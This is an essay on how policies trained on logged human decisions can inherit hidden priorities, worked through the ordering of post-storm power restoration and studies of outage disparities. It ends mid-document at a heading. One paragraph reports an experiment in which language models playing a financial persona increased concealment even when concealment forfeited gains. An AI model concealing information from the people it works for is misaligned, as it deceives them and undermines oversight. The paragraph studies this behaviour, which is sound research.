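# Hidden objectives in policies learned from logged human decisions

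## Logged decisions, and how policies are learned from them

In a system that learns from records of human decisions, a hidden objective is a priority that the system's decisions consistently serve but that its designers did not state or intend. Hospitals record which patients doctors admitted, courts record which defendants judges released, and power companies record which streets dispatchers sent repair crews to first. Engineers can train a system on these records to recommend or make similar decisions in new cases. The system may also learn the priorities of the people who made the recorded decisions, including some that nobody wrote down and some that are unjust.

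The order in which utilities restore electricity after a storm is a useful case to study. Crews are scarce, so every repair delays another, and utilities keep detailed records of outages. The work also has a reputation for neutrality. *Grid development for energy justice and a just transition* (Tormos-Aponte, 2026) describes interviews with emergency and utility officials in Texas, Florida and Puerto Rico after the 2017 hurricanes. When asked about differences between social groups, the officials often dismissed the subject and described their job, with some pride, as a technical one that followed industry protocols. Tormos-Aponte disagrees, arguing that officials still use discretion, especially in emergencies, and that bias can enter with it.

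### What a log holds and what it lacks

A log is a record of past situations, the decisions people took in them, and some of the outcomes. *Data-driven quantification and visualization of resilience metrics of power distribution system* (Wang, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) uses a utility's log of 168,462 outages in Indianapolis between 2004 and 2024. Each entry covers the failure of one component and gives the start and end times to the second, the minutes restoration took, the number of customers who lost power and a code for the cause. The utility's outage management system, the software that tracks faults and repairs, also identifies the damaged part or the device that tripped, so the researchers could map the location. Public files in Massachusetts are coarser. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *massachusetts historic power outages*, they list the town, the number of customers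 affected, the time, the duration and the reason.

None of these fields records what the dispatcher chose, so readers have to infer it from the order in which power returned, and a late restoration can mean either that a district ranked low or that its repair was hard. Ahmad and Dobson (2026) faced a similar problem in *Typical models of the distribution system restoration process*. They studied the records of four US utilities, each with between 6,371 and 32,278 outages, and found that repairs cluster towards the start of a storm's aftermath. At one utility, the average restoration came about 40% of the way between the first and the last. They think this is probably because easy fixes and automatic switching come first and complex repairs come last. That is plausible, but they are inferring motive and difficulty from a list of times.

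Some entries are also wrong or incomplete. Wang and colleagues attribute this to faulty equipment and manual reporting mistakes, and they discarded records that lacked a time, a duration or a customer count. Such cleaning is routine, but if the gaps are more common in some neighbourhoods than in others, it changes whose outages a system learns from.

The Indianapolis system stored no weather data, so Wang and colleagues had to add measurements from 12 weather stations. Weather matters because high wind can keep a crew out of a district and also slow repairs there. Wind is then an unlogged factor, one that influenced both the decision and its outcome but is missing from the log. Statisticians call this a confounder. Another would be a flooded road that the dispatcher heard about by radio, which weather station measurements would not show.

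Even a perfect log records only what followed from the decision somebody took, not what would have followed from the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, gives this as the reason why learning from a fixed record is harder than learning by trial, since a system with only the record cannot test its guesses about untaken actions by trying them.

### Policies and rewards

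A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible decision in each situation. It uses probabilities because people do not always act the same way in situations that look alike in the records. For example, a policy might send a repair crew to the larger of two outages 80% of the time and to the nearer one otherwise.

The behaviour policy is the policy that the people in the log were following, whether or not anyone wrote it down. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines it as the frequency of each action in each situation in the data, so a log has one even if several people with different habits made the decisions. If the day dispatcher favours the biggest outage and the night dispatcher favours the nearest, the log of both shifts has a single behaviour policy, which blends the two dispatchers' policies and differs from both.

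Estimating it can be as simple as counting. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides the number of times an action occurred in a situation by the number of times the situation occurred. The estimate improves as the number of records grows relative to the number of distinct situations. If a situation never occurred, the method gives every action the same probability. Storms rarely repeat themselves exactly, so a practical system has to pool similar situations, and someone has to decide which similarities matter.

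A demonstrator is a person whose logged decisions engineers use to train a system or to infer something. The reward is the number that a learning system is built to maximize, and it should express what the designers want. For a crew that repairs power outages, the reward might be the negative of the total time customers spend without power, or it might also weight a hospital as heavily as a thousand homes. An outage log records the durations and customer counts needed to calculate either version, but not which version to use. Many logs lack even that data. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a set of demonstrations typically contains situations and actions but no reward.

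### Four things to do with a log

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's decision in each situation, and it needs no reward. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) credits the method to Pomerleau's 1991 work and treats it as ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Here, the answer counted as right is whatever the person did, so a cloned policy cannot easily improve on the behaviour policy, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. A cloned policy's small mistakes can also lead it into situations that the log barely contains.

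Offline reinforcement learning also uses the reward. It looks for a policy that earns high reward using only a fixed log, without trying out any new decisions, and can in principle do better than the people in the log. Because the log doesn't record what other decisions would have achieved, many methods keep the new policy close to the one that produced the log or restrict it to actions that somebody took.

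Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward that would explain a demonstrator's decisions. Given a driver's routes through a city, cloning learns the turns, while IRL tries to infer whether the driver was saving time or avoiding tolls. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to Ng and Russell, who in 2000 wanted to model how people and animals learn and to give machines a reward to work with. The problem is difficult because several different rewards can make the same policy the best one, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states.

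Off-policy evaluation uses a log made under one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. It does not train a policy. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes how companies use it to screen recommendation systems before live tests. It is most valuable where an experiment with the new policy would be "impractical or unethical" (*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, 2025). For example, testing a new repair order on a city without power could well be both impractical and unethical.

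The estimate depends on coverage, meaning how often the log contains the decisions that the new policy would make. If crews never started with the smaller outage, the log holds no direct evidence about a policy that would. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists two of the assumptions behind the standard estimates as coverage and that no unlogged factor is at work.

### How utilities order repairs

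American utilities publish the order in which they restore power, and their lists are mostly the same. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Restoring Power After a Storm* (2018) has six steps. Crews first repair power plants, then high-voltage transmission lines, then substations. They next restore power to essential services such as hospitals, nursing homes, fire and police departments and water systems, then repair the lines that will return service to the most customers in the least time, and finally reconnect individual homes. The order of the first three steps is hard to dispute, since a line to a neighbourhood is no use until the substation behind it works. The last three steps involve choosing which people get power back first.

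*Socioeconomic vulnerability and differential impact of severe weather-induced power outages* (Ganz, Duan and Ji, 2023) summarizes the usual order for restoring power: critical infrastructure, then commercial and industrial firms, then as many households as possible as quickly as possible. Ganz gave the same account in Georgetown University's *Do Low-income Communities Experience Longer Power Outages Post-Hurricane?* (2023), but specified that the firms in the second group are large and added that densely populated areas tend to get power back sooner.

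The middle rank is the least well supported of the three. *Understanding the Electric Power Industry’s Response and Restoration Process*, reissued in January 2026 by the Edison Electric Institute, the association of investor-owned utilities, puts neighbourhoods, industries and businesses in a single step. ElectriCities' *Emergency Assistance Program Manual and Restoration Best Practices Guidebook* (2020), written for publicly owned utilities, has a commercial rank, but only for areas that sell necessities such as gas and groceries. Tormos-Aponte describes only two tiers, essential services first and then the repairs that reconnect the most customers per crew. Utilities therefore seem to differ on whether a factory comes before a housing estate, and the choice may also depend on who is on duty.

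A smaller difference is that ElectriCities tells utilities to count individuals rather than meters when they look for the repair that helps the most people, whereas the federal list counts customers, so a block of flats can rank differently under the two. The guidance is cautious about personal need. The Maryland Public Service Commission's *Power Outages* tells residents that utilities cannot offer faster restoration to customers with special needs. ElectriCities warns that medical priority lists tend to consist of people who put themselves forward, so utilities should check the lists with emergency agencies before relying on them. FirstEnergy's *Service Restoration Process* lists six steps and adds that the order may change "due to specific conditions". The people running the restoration decide what counts as such a condition, and their decisions enter the log as repair times.

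Ganz and colleagues call the standard procedure "procedurally fair" but say it does not account for how vulnerable a community is. They found longer outages in poorer counties.

To send crews where the most customers are without power, a utility also has to know where those customers are. Before smart meters, it relied only on telephone calls and its own inspection crews. According to *General Overview of Smart Meters* by NEMA, the trade association of electrical manufacturers, generally under 20% of affected customers report an outage. Some are not at home, and others assume that a neighbour has already called. A smart meter sends a "last gasp" message as it loses power, though not every message arrives. Outage management software can combine these messages with a map of the network to estimate who is affected, but ElectriCities acknowledges that the software may not be worth the cost for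 small utilities, which then need a good call centre. As a result, customer reports can strongly influence which areas are repaired first. In *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that officials in Tallahassee often set the order of repairs by the number of requests from each area.

### Two districts and one crew

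In an invented example with the same elements, small enough to work by hand, a storm causes two faults, one in district A and one in district B. The utility has one crew, and each repair takes a day. Each district has 400 customers without power. Customers in A report 80% of their outages, so the utility receives 320 reports from there. Customers in B report only 40% of theirs, so it receives 160. Both rates are far above NEMA's figure, but the example depends on the difference between them. The utility has logged 100 cases like this one, and in 90 of them the crew went to A first.

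| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers without power | 400 | 400 |
| Outages reported | 320 | 160 |
| Wait if the crew starts in A | 1 day | 2 days |
| Wait if the crew starts in B | 2 days | 1 day |
| Cases in which the crew started there | 90 | 10 |

If the crew starts in A, 400 customers wait one day and 400 wait two, for a total of 400 × 1 + 400 × 2 = 1,200 customer-days without power. The total is the same if it starts in B, so the order only determines which customers wait the second day.

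The behaviour policy, estimated by counting the logged decisions, goes to A first with probability 0.9. Over the 100 cases, a customer in A waits 1.1 days on average and a customer in B waits 1.9. This 0.8-day difference is a restoration disparity, meaning a difference between communities in how long power stays off after comparable damage.

A dispatcher who had only the outage reports would calculate different totals. Starting in A would give 320 × 1 + 160 × 2 = 640 customer-days of reported outages and starting in B would give 800, so A would look more efficient. A dispatcher who cared more about A would also start there. Nobody recorded which reason applied, or why the crew started in B on the other ten occasions. What objective would a policy trained on these 100 cases pursue?

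## What counts as a hidden objective

Dispatchers with quite different priorities could have produced the 100 logged cases, so the cases don't determine what objective a trained policy would pursue. Distinguishing the possibilities requires a more exact definition of a hidden objective, one that specifies what a priority is, what it means to serve one consistently, and who the designers are.

A priority is a tendency to put some people or outcomes ahead of others when they cannot all come first. A difference in waiting times may be evidence of a priority, but it is not itself a priority, because it may result from differences in damage.

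A policy serves a priority consistently if it keeps doing so when other circumstances change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a related test to distinguish an agent from an object that merely happens to be useful. An agent would adapt if its actions had different effects. A rock of the right size will block a pipe, but it would not adapt to a wider one. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change the price if its customers became more sensitive to it. By this standard, most trained policies are not agents, because they stop adapting when training ends. A thermostat is not an agent either, because it would keep switching on a heater that had been altered to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it together as an agent.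 Similarly, a policy trained on dispatchers' decisions gets its priorities from the dispatchers, the engineers and the training procedure, and it can keep serving them after the reasons for them no longer apply.

The designers are the people who chose the log, the inputs and the reward. A priority can be hidden from them even if the people whose decisions were logged know it well. If the designers had written the priority into the reward, it would be open, even if it were objectionable.

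### Other explanations for the same log

A log in which crews start in A 90% of the time could also result from a false belief, a written rule, a constraint or a gap in the records.

A dispatcher who wrongly thinks that A has twice as many customers without power may send the crew there to help the most people. Economists who study discrimination have the same difficulty separating preferences from beliefs. They usually distinguish employers who dislike a group from employers who rely on accurate information about group averages. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, add employers whose beliefs about the averages are wrong, and show that many combinations of preference and belief lead to the same unequal treatment. Fewer than 7% of the economics papers on discrimination they reviewed, from 1990 to 2018, considered wrong beliefs in their analysis.

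A dispatcher may also send crews to the district with the most reports because the manual says so, without any view about who ends up waiting. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a way to tell an aim from a side effect. In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. The money was his aim, because he would no longer want the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect, because he would want the fire just as much if the car were doomed anyway. Now suppose district A has the most reports, but its power is certain to return on the first day wherever the crew goes. A dispatcher whose aim was to restore A's power would be free to start in district B, but one following the manual would still send the crew to A.

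Constraints can produce the pattern too. The crew's depot may be in A, high winds may close the only bridge to B, or the overtime budget may cover only the shorter trip. If so, the pattern should disappear when the constraint does. But whoever decided where to build the depot may have had a priority that a log of crew movements would not contain.

Finally, the pattern may exist only in the log, not in the decisions themselves. Suppose crews started 90 times in each district, but the depot serving B kept paper records and only 10 of its 90 cases reached the database. The log would hold 100 cases, split 90 to 10, even though the utility treated the districts alike. Comparing the log with payroll records might uncover the error, but interviewing the dispatchers about their motives would not.

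### Three dispatchers

Three hypothetical dispatchers choose whether a crew starts in district A or district B. The loyalist favours A regardless of the report counts. The egalitarian values every customer equally and trusts the outage reports. The rule-follower picks the district with more reports. With 320 reports from A and 160 from B, all three choose A. If a muddled instruction sends the crew to the other district one time in ten, all three would produce the same log over 100 decisions, with 90 starts in A and 10 in B.

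Now the utility installs smart meters, which show 400 customers without power in each district, while the reports stay at 320 and 160. The egalitarian believes the meters, sees that neither order saves customer-days over the other, and tosses a coin. The loyalist and the rule-follower choose as they did before.

A different test removes the meters and swaps the report counts, so that 160 come from A and 320 from B. The egalitarian and the rule-follower switch to B, and only the loyalist still favours A.

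| Share of cases in which the crew starts in A | Original log | Meters show 400 and 400 | Reports reversed, no meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalist | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Egalitarian | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Rule-follower | 90% | 90% | 10% |

The meters distinguish the egalitarian from the other two, and the reversed reports distinguish the loyalist, so the two changes together tell all three apart. The original log cannot distinguish them, even with thousands more similar cases, because A would have more reports in every one.

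The tests work this neatly only because the loyalist's preference has no limit. A milder loyalist might count each customer in A as one and a half customers. With the reports reversed, A would score 160 × 1.5 = 240 against 320 for B, so the crew would go to B. With the meters showing equal numbers, A would score 600 against 400, so the crew would go to A. The milder loyalist therefore makes the same choice as the rule-follower in both tests. To tell them apart, someone would have to reverse the reports and supply the meter readings at the same time, in which case the milder loyalist would choose A and the rule-follower would choose B.

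Bohren and colleagues ran an experiment much like the meter test. They asked online participants to act as employers and make wage offers to people who had taken a 50-question maths test. The employers saw each worker's nationality, age and gender, but not the score. On average, they offered Indian workers 2.14 cents more than Americans, although the Americans had scored slightly higher. The employers expected Indians to score 2.72 points higher. An analyst who assumed that the employers' beliefs were accurate would have concluded instead that they preferred Indians. When the researchers told the employers the true averages, the gap in offers shrank by between 50% and 82%, depending on the statistical controls.

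Bohren and colleagues conclude that wrong beliefs explain most of the original gap. That seems right, but the rest of the gap need not reflect a preference. They did not ask about beliefs again, and some employers may not have fully accepted the new figures. A dispatcher who sees the meter readings and still chooses A may likewise distrust the meters. A preference can also be mistaken for a wrong belief, because hostility towards a group can produce a false belief about it. Correct figures are then unlikely to change the decision.

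*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment on language models that resembles the reversed reports. The experiment gave models a persona whose stated objective was to maximize quarterly returns, and varied whether concealment preserved or forfeited the gains on a position. If the objective explained the behaviour, the persona should have increased concealment when it preserved the gains and reduced it when it forfeited them. In one version of the scenario, the persona increased concealment in Google's Gemma by 12 percentage points when the gains were preserved and by 3 points when they were forfeited. In Alibaba's Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. The stated objective therefore does not explain the behaviour, at least not by itself. The result is exploratory, however, because checks on how the models represented the payoffs fell below the researchers'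 standard. A model that had misunderstood the payoffs could behave the same way, which is the problem of false belief again.

### Behaving as if, and representing a goal

The claim that a policy behaves as if it valued A's early restoration is about what the policy does across a range of situations. It is a different claim that the policy represents A's early restoration as a goal, because that is about something inside the policy that helps produce its decisions.

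Economists have argued about a similar distinction in people since 1938, when Paul Samuelson tried to do without unobservable preferences and work from choices alone. In the boldest version of this approach, revealed preference theory, a preference is just a pattern in choices. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) defends two common objections to it. One is that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows the chooser's beliefs. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream, anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly. The egalitarian dispatcher has made much the same mistake as Sam. The other objection is that if a preference for A is just the pattern of choosing A, it cannot also cause that pattern. *Private and Public Preferences* gives the example of someone who joins a riot against the government. This person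 evidently prefers rioting to not rioting, but may not want a new government and may simply think it dangerous not to join.

Researchers who study artificial systems often claim only that a system behaves as if it had a goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that treating a system as having beliefs and goals can be useful. It models an agent as if it were trying to maximize the probability of some goal event, and compares the agent's behaviour with what an ideally rational agent would do. Other researchers also consider what happens inside the system. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine internal representations and dispositions to act as separate aspects of whether ChatGPT has a mind.

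In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the behaviour and internal representations of a language model that had to cross a grid to reach a goal square. In some grids they placed a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. To some extent, it behaved as if keys were valuable, although the task gave it no reason to. The researchers also trained probes, small programs that read information from a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid showing the model's position and the goal. They argue against relying on behaviour alone because a system may fail to reach a goal through lack of ability, and a system with a bad goal may behave well when that serves the goal.

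In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that either method can measure goals objectively. A mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Similarly, the loyalist might favour A, wealthy districts in general, or wherever the mayor lives. Each new test leaves finer distinctions untested. This is a serious objection to talking about "the" goal of a policy, but it matters much less for narrower questions, such as whether the policy would still send the crew to A if the reports were reversed.

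For the study of policies learned from logs, the "as if" claim is enough, provided it covers altered cases as well as logged ones. Customers in B wait just as long whatever the policy represents internally, and a regulator can require a different order of repairs without a theory of how the network works. Motives matter more when the aim is to understand the dispatchers. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes this distinction. If engineers only want to imitate a demonstrator, the preferences they infer can be wrong as long as they help the imitation, but if they want to know what the person values, accuracy is crucial. Accuracy is also hard to achieve. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any reward is compatible with any behaviour,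 given a suitable assumption about how the person plans.

There is also a mathematical limit on what behaviour can show about a system's intentions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a system that maximizes a measure of success between 0 and 1 and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where people observe it. They say that it "intends" to be fair if, according to its own model of the world, a person's expected success would be the same had that person belonged to a different group. Suppose that the average success for one group is 0.6. The system could then expect a change of group to make a difference of anything from −0.6 to 0.4. This range includes zero whatever the average, so behaviour can never prove that the system intends to be unfair. The range is also always 1 wide, so behaviour can never show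 that the system is close to fair.

This result concerns what the system believes would happen to people in a hypothetical world. Engineers can still change the reports in a file, rerun the policy and see where it sends the crew. Anyone studying a human dispatcher lacks this advantage, because the dispatcher would remember the storm the second time.

### The inheritance argument

The concern about training on human decisions rests on an argument with three premises:

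1. The pattern in the log expresses a priority.
2. Training reproduces the pattern.
3. The usual evaluation does not expose it.
4. Therefore, the deployed policy serves that priority.

Premise 1 is false if the log came from the egalitarian or the rule-follower, or if the cause was the location of a depot or a box of paper records. If the waits in the log are real, this makes little difference to customers in B, but the remedy depends on the cause. Meters would correct the egalitarian's mistake and the rule-follower needs a better rule, but the loyalist would ignore the meters and might find a way around the rule.

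Premise 2 can be true of the logged cases but false of the priority behind them. A always has more reports in the log, so a policy that responds to the number of reports makes the same decisions there as one that responds to the name of the district. Training on the loyalist's log could therefore produce a policy that follows the reports, and training on the egalitarian's log could produce one that favours A regardless, which would be a hidden objective that no dispatcher ever held. The argument requires training to reproduce the pattern in new conditions as well as old ones. The premise fails altogether if the designers' reward pulls the policy far enough away from the log, for instance by penalizing unequal waits. A reward based only on customer-days would not pull it away in this example, because both orders score the same.

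Whether premise 3 holds depends on what the evaluators measure. They often check how frequently a cloned policy agrees with human decisions that the engineers held back from training. A policy that always started in A would agree with 90 of the 100 logged decisions, and one that tossed a coin would agree with about 50. The first policy therefore scores higher, although it always makes B wait until the second day, which is a larger disparity than the dispatchers produced. Total customer-days would not reveal the disparity either. A table of average waits by district would show it, but not the reason for it.

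Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion holds only if nobody intervenes after deployment. A utility might let its dispatchers overrule the policy. That would help if they noticed the pattern and objected to it, but they may be the same people whose decisions were logged.

### When an inherited priority is unjust

A priority can be hidden without being unjust. Judging whether it is unjust requires separating the fairness of a procedure from the fairness of its outcome, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on justice lists among the major distinctions in the subject. Sometimes a fair procedure is all that fairness requires. If districts A and B are alike in every relevant respect, a coin toss is fair, and the loser has no complaint. Over many storms, each district would wait 1.5 days on average. In other cases, an independent standard determines the right result.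 A criminal trial should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and a procedure that regularly failed to do so would be bad even if the court applied it evenly.

Sending crews where the most reports come from is unfair to customers, even though the procedure looks fair because every report counts the same. A and B each have 400 customers without power, but the rule favors A because people in B report fewer of their outages. A utility that couldn't have known about the difference in reporting has some excuse, but it is hard to see what excuse it would have once it has meters.

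A coin toss could also lead to an unfair outcome. If more people in B depend on electric medical equipment, or cannot afford a generator or a hotel room, equal waits will do more harm in B. *Energy inequality and clientelism in the wake of disasters* (Tormos-Aponte, García-López and Painter, 2021), a study of Puerto Rico after Hurricane María, has the subtitle "From colorblind to affirmative power restoration". A colourblind procedure, such as the coin toss, ignores differences between social groups, while an affirmative one deliberately gives weight to disadvantage. Under an affirmative standard, the fair policy might be to start in B most of the time.

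Customers in B may also have another kind of complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers both comparative complaints, about how a system treats some people relative to others, and non-comparative ones, about how it treats them regardless of anyone else. B's customers might make the comparative complaint that they waited longer than A's, which making A wait longer would answer. They might also object that two days without power is too long, however long A's customers waited.

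On this view, an inherited priority is unjust when it makes people wait for a reason the utility could not defend to them. The loyalist's attachment to A is clearly such a reason. Other unstated priorities are easy to defend. A dispatcher may know that the lifts in a tower block in A stop without power and that many of the tenants are elderly, or that several people on one street use home oxygen and never joined the medical list. In the log, decisions based on this knowledge would look exactly like favouritism towards A. If engineers forced an even split, the statistics would improve, but the policy would no longer reflect this knowledge and those residents would wait longer for power.

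Bohren and colleagues similarly warn against inferring prejudice from a preference. Employers in their study offered women only 1.05 cents less than men, although women had scored 3.32 points lower. The standard method would attribute the difference between those figures to prejudice against men, but people may also narrow such a gap because they think it fair. Judges may also pursue aims beyond a decision's stated purpose. Designers who find an unexplained preference for A should therefore ask the dispatchers about it before removing it through training.

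## What storm restoration records show about who waits

A system can inherit a priority from a log only if the logged decisions reflected one, as premise 1 of the inheritance argument assumes. For storm restoration, this means some communities must have waited longer than others with comparable damage because of where dispatchers sent crews. There is good evidence of unequal waits after American hurricanes, but much less evidence about the cause, because few researchers have seen records of where crews went.

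### Longer outages in poorer counties

Ganz and colleagues studied eight hurricanes that struck the southeastern United States between 2017 and 2020 and found that outages lasted longer in poorer counties. They used county-level counts of customers without power, which a data company collects from utilities. They measured each county's outage from when the number of customers without power peaked until it fell below 5% of all customers. The storms affected 588 counties in nine states, some more than once, and the main analysis covers 862 county-storm pairs.

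They ranked the counties with the Social Vulnerability Index, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes for emergency planners. Its socioeconomic theme combines measures such as poverty, housing costs, education and health insurance. Three other themes cover household characteristics such as age and disability, racial and ethnic minority status, and housing and transport.

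Before any adjustment, outages that left 3,000 customers without power at the peak lasted about 340 minutes in counties with below-average socioeconomic vulnerability and about 1,270 minutes in counties with above-average vulnerability. Some of that difference could come from the weather, since a storm may happen to hit poor counties harder.

The usual remedy is regression, which estimates how outage length varies with one factor while the others stay fixed. Ordinary regression treats every county as a separate piece of evidence, but neighbouring counties are not really separate. The same band of wind crosses both, and they may share a utility and its crews. Ganz and colleagues therefore used a model in which each county's outage also depends on its neighbours:

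log(outage length) = ρ × neighbours' average log(outage length) + β × the county's own characteristics + θ × neighbours' average characteristics + storm and state adjustments + error

The estimate for ρ was 0.38, so long outages cluster. The characteristics included the four themes, the peak number of customers without power, population, area, wind speed, flood risk and the investor-owned utilities' share of customers. Moving a county from the bottom of the socioeconomic vulnerability ranking to the top adds 0.589 to the logarithm of its outage length, including the effects that pass through its neighbours and back. A tenth of that distance multiplies the length by e^0.0589, or 1.061, so each decile of socioeconomic vulnerability goes with an outage 6.1% longer, or about 170 minutes on average. None of the other three themes had a statistically significant effect, meaning one too large to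 attribute easily to chance.

The result holds up fairly well. Three simpler models gave estimates between 112 and 144 minutes per decile. The effect shrinks to about 3.9% when the model includes only the socioeconomic theme and not the other three. Counties that rank high on one theme tend to rank high on the others, and in the full model the other themes are associated with slightly shorter outages. The 3.9% figure is probably the better guide for a real poor county, with all its other characteristics.

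The evidence from individual storms is weaker. The estimate was negative for Isaias and positive for the other seven storms, but only two of the positive estimates, for Michael and Sally, were significant at the usual 5% level. The effect was much larger for hurricanes that made landfall on the Gulf coast than for the two that made landfall on the Atlantic coast, although that difference could be due to chance. Smitha Rao and colleagues also found longer outages in socioeconomically vulnerable Gulf Coast counties between 2017 and 2022, according to Ohio State University.

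The evidence that there is no racial gap is weaker than the evidence for an economic one. Ganz and colleagues caution against treating their result as firm evidence of no gap, because county averages can hide large differences between neighbourhoods. In one check, which kept only counties where winds reached 34 knots, counties that ranked higher on the minority theme had significantly shorter outages, and the effect was almost as large as the socioeconomic one.

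These adjustments don't account for how much damage crews had to repair. A blown fuse and a mile of fallen poles can each cut off 3,000 customers, but the poles take far longer to fix. Ganz and colleagues suggest that poorer places may wait longer because of past underinvestment in their infrastructure, or because they are further from the commercial and industrial centres that restoration procedures prioritise. Only the second explanation concerns the order of repairs, and it could hold without any dispatcher favouring anyone.

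Many dispatch decisions also concern areas smaller than a county. If districts A and B were in the same county and the crew always left B until last, the data would still contain only one outage length for the whole county.

### Losing power and getting it back

A poor neighbourhood could lose power more often, lose more of it, or wait longer to get it back. *Hurricane power outage burden lands unequally* (Lim, Román-Palacios and colleagues, 2026) studies these separately as occurrence, severity and recovery. It uses satellite measurements of how bright each census tract was at night, rather than utility reports. Tracts are much smaller than counties, so the data can show differences between neighbourhoods. The study covers 30 hurricanes between 2012 and 2024 and 156,032 tract-storm pairs in 18 states.

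A tract counted as having an outage if its brightness fell by more than a set amount between a few weeks before the storm and three days after landfall. About a third of the pairings met that test. Severity was the size of the drop, and recovery was the share of the lost light that had returned by day 30. Recovery averaged 77%.

The largest gap was in whether an outage occurred. For every 10 percentile points that a tract ranked higher on the minority theme, which here also includes limited English, the probability of an outage rose by 3.47 percentage points. A tract at the 75th percentile was therefore about 17 points more likely to have an outage than one at the 25th. These figures are adjusted for wind speed, distance from the storm's track and the particular hurricane. The gap remained when Lim and colleagues compared only tracts in the same county during the same storm (1.96 points per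 10 percentile points) or only tracts in the same utility's territory (3.39 points).

Adjusting for land cover made the most difference. Adding tree canopy and paved surfaces to the model reduced the gap by 80%, from 3.50 points to 0.70, though it was still significant. Land cover could be the real cause of the gap, or it could be a step in the process, if segregation influenced both where people live and what kind of electrical network they have. Lim and colleagues say that observational data cannot show which explanation is right.

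They conclude that disparities exist before restoration begins. If so, changing the order of repairs could remove only part of the inequality. But their occurrence measure does not capture the moment power fails. The day-three figure combines images from the second to fourth day after landfall, when crews may already have restored many areas. In Ganz and colleagues' example of counties with 3,000 customers out, both averages were under a day.

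Suppose that, in the two-district example, the repair in B takes 2.6 days instead of one and the crew starts in A. Power returns to A after one day and to B after 3.6. On day three, a satellite would record an outage in B and none in A, although both lost power in the same storm. Some of the gap in outage occurrence could therefore be a gap in restoration time. Restoration time is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because minority tracts tend to be more built up, and utilities usually restore dense areas sooner.

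The severity gap is weaker evidence of inequality. Tracts that ranked higher on the minority theme lost more light, but brightly lit areas have more light to lose. The association disappeared when Lim and colleagues measured the loss as a share of normal brightness, and also when they adjusted for land cover.

In recovery, the stage where dispatchers have most influence, the housing and transport theme showed the clearest association. For every 10 percentile points higher on that theme, the share of lost light that had returned by day 30 was 0.42 percentage points lower. The difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles is therefore about 2 points, which is small compared with the 77% average. Socioeconomic vulnerability was also associated with slower recovery (0.29 points), in line with the county results, but this estimate was only just significant. The estimate for the minority theme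 was slightly larger than either, at 0.48 points, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The housing theme combines people in quite different circumstances. When Lim and colleagues examined its parts separately, recovery was slower where more households had no car or lived in crowded homes, but faster where more lived in mobile homes. Their strictest test compared tracts within a county and adjusted for land cover. They write that the recovery gap in this test remains mainly for housing, but their table shows a significant result for the minority theme and not for housing. Some vulnerable neighbourhoods seem to recover a little more slowly, but it is unclear which kind of vulnerability matters.

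The recovery analysis also has a selection problem, because it includes only tracts that lost power. Suppose B's old lines fail in any gale, while A's newer lines fail only in the worst winds. A would then appear in the data only with severe damage, while B would often appear with minor damage that is quicker to repair. The data might therefore show no gap even if the utility habitually left B until last. Statisticians call this collider bias, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that it could affect their results. They adjust for how much light each tract lost, but that does not show what broke. The day-three measure makes the selection worse by excluding tracts where crews had already restored power.

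Decisions can affect who loses power as well as how soon it returns. During winter storm Uri in Texas in February 2021, power companies cut off customers to keep the grid from collapsing. *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Shah et al., 2023) used night lights to map the outages by census block group, an area smaller than a tract. About 33% of people lost power in the fifth of areas with the largest minority share, compared with 18–19% in predominantly white areas. Among areas with large minority populations, the wealthier ones fared worst. Texas law gives priority to areas with critical facilities such as hospitals and police stations, but the locations of these facilities did not explain the racial gap.

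Shah and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. Damaged equipment contributed to the outages, but someone also chose many of the circuits that lost power. A gap in who lost power can therefore also reflect a priority, although not one about repairs.

### Exposure, equipment or the order of repairs

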